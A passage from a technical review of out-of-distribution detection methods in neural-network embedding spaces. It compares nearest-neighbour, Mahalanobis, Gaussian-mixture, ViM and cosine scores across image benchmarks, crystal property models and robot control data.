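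For ordinary photographs, large pretrained encoders have since reduced the need for special training. Barkley and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to DINOv3 embeddings of the CIFAR-10 training data. Its AUROC was higher than DDU's on SVHN at every encoder size, and its best result was also higher on CIFAR-100. The comparison favours DINOv3 because DDU's network saw only CIFAR-10 images, but anyone with such an encoder can get these results without training a network.

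The choice of training probably still matters most during fine-tuning. Müller and Hein compared two vision transformers that differed only in their final training on ImageNet. One detected out-of-distribution inputs much better than the other, and scaling the embeddings to unit length did not fully close the gap.

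## Do mixture densities detect better than other feature-space distances?

No score is best on every dataset. On ImageNet, Gaussians with a shared covariance beat nearest-neighbour distance once the embeddings are scaled to unit length, while on CIFAR-10 nearest-neighbour distance does slightly better. There is less evidence on mixture densities themselves than it appears, because two comparisons from 2026 that include a "Gaussian mixture" score inputs by Mahalanobis distance rather than log density.

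### Nearest-neighbour distance is a density estimate

Sun and colleagues proposed the nearest-neighbour score for neural networks in 2022. It is the distance $r_k(z)$ from an embedding $z$ to the $k$-th closest training embedding, usually after scaling all embeddings to unit length. It needs no class labels or covariance.

This distance ranks inputs by a rough density estimate. In $D$ dimensions, a ball of radius $r$ has volume $V_D r^D$, where $V_D = \pi^{D/2}/\Gamma(D/2+1)$. The ball that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour holds $k$ of the $N$ training embeddings, or a share $k/N$ of the probability. Dividing this share by the volume gives

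$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{N\,V_D\,r_k(z)^D}, \qquad -\log \hat p(z) = D\log r_k(z) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every input, so a larger distance always means a lower estimated density.

The estimate is rough because it treats the density as constant inside the ball. In the previous section's example, half of the class lies around −5 on a line and half around 5, each with variance 1. With 1,000 training examples and $k=10$, the tenth neighbour of the point 5 is about 0.025 away, which gives the correct density of 0.2. At the empty midpoint, the tenth neighbour is about 2.7 away and the estimate is 0.0019, more than a thousand times too high. The midpoint still scores as far more anomalous than the point 5, whereas under a single Gaussian fitted to the class it would score as the most normal point.

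Nearest-neighbour distances can also reflect a cluster's shape, without estimating a covariance. In the earlier example, the class had variance 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, and the shared covariance did not distinguish (2, 0) from (0, 2). Among 5,000 training examples of that class, the tenth-nearest is about 0.08 from (2, 0) and about 0.9 from (0, 2).

Neighbour distance loses this flexibility in high dimensions. Suppose a class has 5,000 training examples and a variance of 1 in each of 512 directions. A new member is then about 23 units from the class mean but about 30 from its fiftieth neighbour, so a ball around it that reaches that neighbour also contains the class mean. On average, the squared distance to a random training example in the class is the squared distance to the mean plus the total variance of the class. Neighbour distance therefore ranks inputs much as a spherical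 Gaussian would. Real embeddings vary mostly in fewer directions, so their neighbours are closer and more informative.

### Cosine similarity

For unit-length embeddings, a larger cosine means a smaller distance, so the largest cosine between an input and any training embedding ranks inputs the same way as the distance to the nearest neighbour. Other cosine scores compare the input with one vector per class, either the class mean or the classifier's weight vector. On unit-length embeddings, these scores behave much like a Gaussian mixture with a shared spherical covariance.

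### ViM and the residual

ViM (virtual-logit matching), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from principal component analysis. If the columns of $P$ are the leading directions of variation in the training embeddings and $\mu$ is their mean, the residual is the length of what those directions leave out:

$$r(z) = \left\|(I - PP^\top)(z-\mu)\right\|.$$

ViM turns the residual into an output for an extra, imaginary class and puts it in a softmax with the classifier's real outputs $\ell_k$:

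$$S_{\text{ViM}}(z) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(z)}}{e^{\alpha r(z)} + \sum_k e^{\ell_k}}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts the residual on the same scale as the outputs. If the largest output is 12 and the others are negligible, an input with $\alpha r(z) = 5$ gets a score of 0.001, and an input with $\alpha r(z) = 14$ gets 0.88.

Mahalanobis distance also responds to deviations outside the main directions, but a direction with almost no variance can dominate it. ViM's residual weights all the remaining directions equally, so it is less sensitive to errors in estimating very small variances. The residual excludes the main directions, so ViM relies on the classifier's outputs to detect deviations along them.

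### Memory, cost and small samples

The table compares the scores for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 768-dimensional embeddings. It assumes an exact search for neighbours and single-precision numbers.

| Score | Memory | Multiplications per input | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 3.9 GB | 980 million | Ordinary distance reflects similarity |
| Gaussians, full per-class covariance | 2.4 GB | 590 million | Each class is Gaussian |
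| Gaussians, shared full covariance | 5 MB | 1.4 million | Each class is Gaussian with the same shape |
| ViM | At most 5 MB | At most 1.4 million | Training data lie near a flat subspace |
| Cosine with class vectors | 3 MB | 0.8 million | Direction identifies the class |

The computation needed for nearest-neighbour search grows with the training set, but this is a serious drawback only in comparison with compact mixtures, such as one with a shared covariance. The ratio between the first two rows is the number of examples per class divided by the number of dimensions, here 1.7. If a class has fewer examples than dimensions, searching all the examples takes less computation than evaluating per-class covariances. Approximate search or a random subset of the training data can reduce the computation for nearest neighbours further.

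Nearest-neighbour distances avoid inverting a full covariance matrix, which is unstable with few examples. But they improve little with more data when a class fills many dimensions. In the 512-dimensional example, going from 50 training examples to 5,000 brings the nearest one only about 4% closer. A mixture improves faster if its assumptions hold, because every example helps to estimate the variance in every direction.

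### Tests on photographs

*MahaVar* has the most useful recent comparison on OpenOOD. The CIFAR results come from ResNet-18 classifiers, and the ImageNet results are averages over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B. Each figure is also an average over all the near and far OOD sets. NNGuide multiplies the classifier's energy score by a term based on the energy and cosine similarity of the nearest training examples.

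| Score | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.918 | 45.7% | 0.784 | 78.7% | 0.834 | 63.1% |
| ViM | 0.901 | 57.5% | 0.792 | 77.9% | 0.859 | 54.7% |
| NNGuide | 0.902 | 40.4% | 0.807 | 78.1% | 0.864 | 56.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.881 | 66.5% | 0.669 | 90.7% | 0.802 | 62.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ (unit length) | 0.908 | 49.6% | 0.828 | 70.3% | 0.878 | 47.4% |
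| MahaVar | 0.911 | 45.6% | 0.838 | 68.0% | 0.886 | 44.7% |

All three Mahalanobis scores use one full covariance for all classes. On the original embeddings, the Mahalanobis score has a lower AUROC than nearest neighbours on all three benchmarks. When the embeddings are scaled to unit length, it clearly beats nearest neighbours on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Nearest-neighbour searches normally use unit-length embeddings, so comparing them with the original Mahalanobis score changes both the scaling and the distance, and can easily give the wrong impression of which distance is better.

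On ImageNet, the advantage of Mahalanobis++ over nearest neighbours depends on the OOD dataset. Its FPR95 is 22.2% on iNaturalist, compared with 56.9% for nearest neighbours, and 62.0% on NINCO, compared with 75.8%. On Textures the two are almost equal, at 35.3% and 36.9%.

Comparing an input with class means instead of individual images seems to explain more of the advantage than the covariance does, at least for these three encoders. When *MahaVar*'s ablation replaced the Mahalanobis distance to the class means with Euclidean distance, the average ImageNet AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.878 for Mahalanobis++ and 0.834 for nearest neighbours. A class mean averages many images, so it is much less noisy than any single image, but computing it requires class labels.

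None of these scores is the log density of a mixture with separate covariances. The best ImageNet evidence on that score is still Müller and Hein's comparison across 44 encoders. Their mixture, which they called GMN, did better than nearest neighbours on near OOD data and much worse on far OOD data.

### Using the distances to all classes

The score that *MahaVar* proposes adds the variance of an input's squared distances to the $K$ class means:

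$$S(z) = \min_k d_k^2(z) - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_k\!\left[d_k^2(z)\right].$$

A typical member of a class is close to one mean and far from all the others, so its squared distances to the means have a high variance, which lowers the OOD score. Suppose there are ten classes and two inputs both have a squared distance of 10 to their nearest mean. The first has a squared distance of 50 to each of the other nine means, and the second has 30. The variances are 144 and 36, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the first input scores 2.8 and the second scores 8.2. The Mahalanobis score is the same for both.

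A mixture density scores these inputs the opposite way. It sums over classes, so being closer to the other nine classes raises an input's density and makes it look slightly more normal. If embeddings followed the mixture and low density were the right definition of OOD, adding the variance term could only make the ranking worse. Its success suggests that OOD images land between the classes more often than the density alone would indicate.

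The geometry of neural collapse offers an explanation. Assume that the class means have equal length $R$, are spread at equal angles and add up to zero. For an embedding of length 1,

$$\|z-\mu_k\|^2 = 1 + R^2 - 2\,z^\top\mu_k, \qquad \operatorname{Var}_k\!\left[\|z-\mu_k\|^2\right] = \frac{4R^2}{K-1}\,\|P_\mu z\|^2,$$

where $P_\mu z$ is the part of the embedding that lies in the subspace spanned by the class means. The rest of the embedding has squared length $1-\|P_\mu z\|^2$, so a high variance means a small residual. In this ideal case the variance term is thus close to ViM's residual, with the class means defining the main subspace.

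On average, in-distribution images did have a larger share of their length in that subspace than OOD images. This held for all 22 combinations of encoder and dataset in which the encoder had at least as many dimensions as the dataset had classes. The ideal arrangement of 1,000 class means requires at least 999 dimensions, and ViT-B has 768. The variance term raised the AUROC by 0.003 on ViT-B, compared with 0.012 on each of the other two ImageNet encoders.

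The variance alone reaches an AUROC of only 0.599 on ImageNet, so it is useful only as a supplement. The gain over Mahalanobis++ is also small, and the comparison is not quite equal because *MahaVar* tunes $\alpha$ on OpenOOD's validation data, which for ImageNet include OOD images, while the Mahalanobis++ score has no such parameter.

### How much does the encoder decide?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on 280 VGG-13 convolutional networks trained from scratch and 40 fine-tuned vision transformers. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They divided the OOD datasets into near, middle and far by distance in the latent space of CLIP, a separate encoder trained on images and text.

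Their main measure was AUGRC, which averages the risk from wrongly accepted inputs over all thresholds. They used only OOD images and correctly classified in-distribution images, so within one pair of datasets AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC. For each condition, they reported a group of leading scores that statistical tests could not distinguish.

The leading scores differed sharply between the two kinds of encoder:

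| OOD data | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest classifier output | Mixed, including ViM and Mahalanobis++ |
| Middle | Cosine with class weights, distance to the decision boundary, energy | Reconstruction error of kernel principal component analysis |
| Far | Cosine with class weights, distance to the decision boundary, NNGuide | ViM, the residual alone, and pNML, a score from the classifier's outputs |

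Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this to neural collapse. One of their eight measures is zero when the classifier's weight vectors line up perfectly with the class means. It averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 on the VGG-13 networks and between 0.85 and 1.27 on the transformers. Cosine with a weight vector measures class membership well only if the vector points towards the class mean. On the transformers it often does not, which may give an advantage to scores based on the subspace instead.

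Networks with more similar collapse measures also had more similar rankings of the scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. A model trained on the VGG-13 results could use these measures alone to suggest a shortlist of scores for ResNet-18 classifiers. The best score on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest single choice and the best score available. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, the shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same size. The method therefore works between related convolutional networks but is not yet a general way to choose a detector.

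The two encoders differ in both architecture and pretraining, so either or both could explain the contrast in their results. The VGG-13 networks were trained only on the small datasets, whereas the transformers had already been trained on ImageNet.

The performance of Gaussian scores also depends on the dataset. On the small datasets, scaling embeddings to unit length, as Mahalanobis++ does, improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformers, but Mahalanobis++ was rarely in the leading group. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, compared with 6% for the original Mahalanobis score. Projecting the VGG-13 embeddings onto their main directions improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, which suggests that low-variance directions were hurting it, but the improvement wasn't enough to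 put it in the leading group. The analysis includes neither a mixture log density nor a plain nearest-neighbour score, so it can't show which of those two detects better.

### Encoders without classes

A network that predicts a number has no class clusters, so it is a natural case for an unlabelled mixture. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on graph neural networks that predict properties of crystals, such as stiffness or refractive index. They divided materials by composition or crystal structure, trained on the larger group and treated the smaller as OOD. Five properties, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the data gave 264 usable settings.

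Yu and colleagues fit a mixture of 1 to 128 components, choosing the number by BIC, and use a Mahalanobis distance as the score. They do not specify the type of covariance, so the result is hard to relate to the choice between shared and per-class covariances. The table gives average AUROCs over all settings, over the divisions by composition, and for two of the network designs.

| Score | All settings | Composition | ALIGNN, 256 dimensions | SchNet, 64 dimensions |
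|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cosine with a training example | 0.531 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.529 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.526 | 0.545 | 0.536 | 0.515 |
| Normalizing flow, log density | 0.520 | 0.543 | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| Kernel density, log density | 0.518 | 0.537 | 0.539 | 0.498 |
| Gaussian mixture, distance | 0.513 | 0.530 | 0.532 | 0.498 |
| 20 nearest neighbours | 0.512 | 0.529 | 0.502 | 0.509 |
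| Residual alone | 0.509 | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.493 |

All of these are close to chance. The residual here is ViM without the classifier's outputs, because the network predicts a single number and has no class outputs.

The cosine score leads because it uses only the nearest neighbour, which perhaps helps because the materials form many small groups. Its lead is therefore little evidence for cosines themselves. The neighbour scores in this test also use unit-length embeddings, so the largest cosine gives the same ranking as a search with $k=1$. The average falls from 0.531 with one neighbour to 0.512 with 20 and 0.508 with 50.

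Yu and colleagues tested whether the embeddings contained any signal by training a linear classifier to separate in-distribution from OOD samples, using OOD labels that a detector would not have. For three of the five properties, the classifier did no better than guessing, so there was no reason to expect any choice of covariance to help. For refractive index and shear stiffness, it averaged about 0.60, compared with 0.57 and 0.56 for the best detector.

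Even for those two properties, the classifier clearly beat chance in only 32 of 116 settings. Averaging over all 264 settings therefore greatly shrinks any difference between detectors. If one score beat another by 0.1 in those 32 settings and tied everywhere else, the averages would differ by only 0.012. The 0.018 gap between the largest cosine and the mixture may come from large differences in a few settings or small differences in many.

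Some of the groups treated as out-of-distribution were also not very different from the training data. Highly symmetric crystals, for example, tended to lie near the centre of the training data. A low AUROC on such a group is not really a failure of the detector.

The scores were more useful for avoiding bad predictions. Yu and colleagues rejected the inputs with the highest scores and measured how much the average error fell, on a scale where 0 matches random rejection and 1 matches always rejecting the worst predictions first. The two methods were again almost tied, with 0.34 for the mixture and 0.36 for ten nearest neighbours.

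### A win for mixtures on robot data

*Act, Think or Abstain* (March 2026) reports the clearest advantage for a mixture over nearest neighbours. It studies robots controlled by a network that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. Before each task, a detector determines whether the robot should act, reason further or refuse.

The mixture has three components in 64 dimensions. Each component has its own full covariance, with a small fixed amount of shrinkage, and the score is only the distance to the nearest component. The alternative score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest training example in the same 64 dimensions. A small network then turns the scores into one of the three decisions.

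The table gives F1 scores for two robot models, averaged over the three decisions. F1 combines the share of decisions made that were correct with the share of cases found, and 100% is perfect.

| Input to the decision network | SmolVLA | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, images | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| Mixture, images | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Mixture, images and text together | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Three separate mixtures and nearest neighbour | 71.4 | 73.3 |
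| The embedding itself, no distance score | 62.3 | 62.8 |

On images alone, the mixture leads by 10 to 11 points. With three covariances in 64 dimensions, it needs about 12,000 multiplications per input, as many as a nearest-neighbour search through 192 stored examples, so it takes less computation when the training set is larger than that. The nearest-neighbour detector got much worse with 64 examples in total. The mixture on images and text together reached 76% with 1% of the data, or roughly 600 examples, and 83% with 5%.

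The experimental design favours the mixture. Its number of components came from a search for the best F1 on a validation set that included failed tasks, while the neighbour score used $k=1$ without a comparable search. The mixture also rescales every direction by its variance, unlike the neighbour distance. A nearest-neighbour search on rescaled embeddings would show how much of the mixture's 10-point advantage comes from the rescaling.

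The test also measures something different from ordinary OOD detection. A task is labelled "act" if the robot completed it and "refuse" if the robot failed, whatever dataset it came from. The "reason further" examples are artificial embeddings, made by mixing the embeddings of a completed task and a failed one.

The distances show that the Gaussians fit the data poorly. A typical sample from a 64-dimensional Gaussian is about 8 standard deviations from its mean. In one task that the robot correctly treated as familiar, the image embedding was 642 away from the nearest component. The decision network could still use such distances because it learned its thresholds from labelled successes and failures. A threshold based on the Gaussian model alone would have rejected the task.
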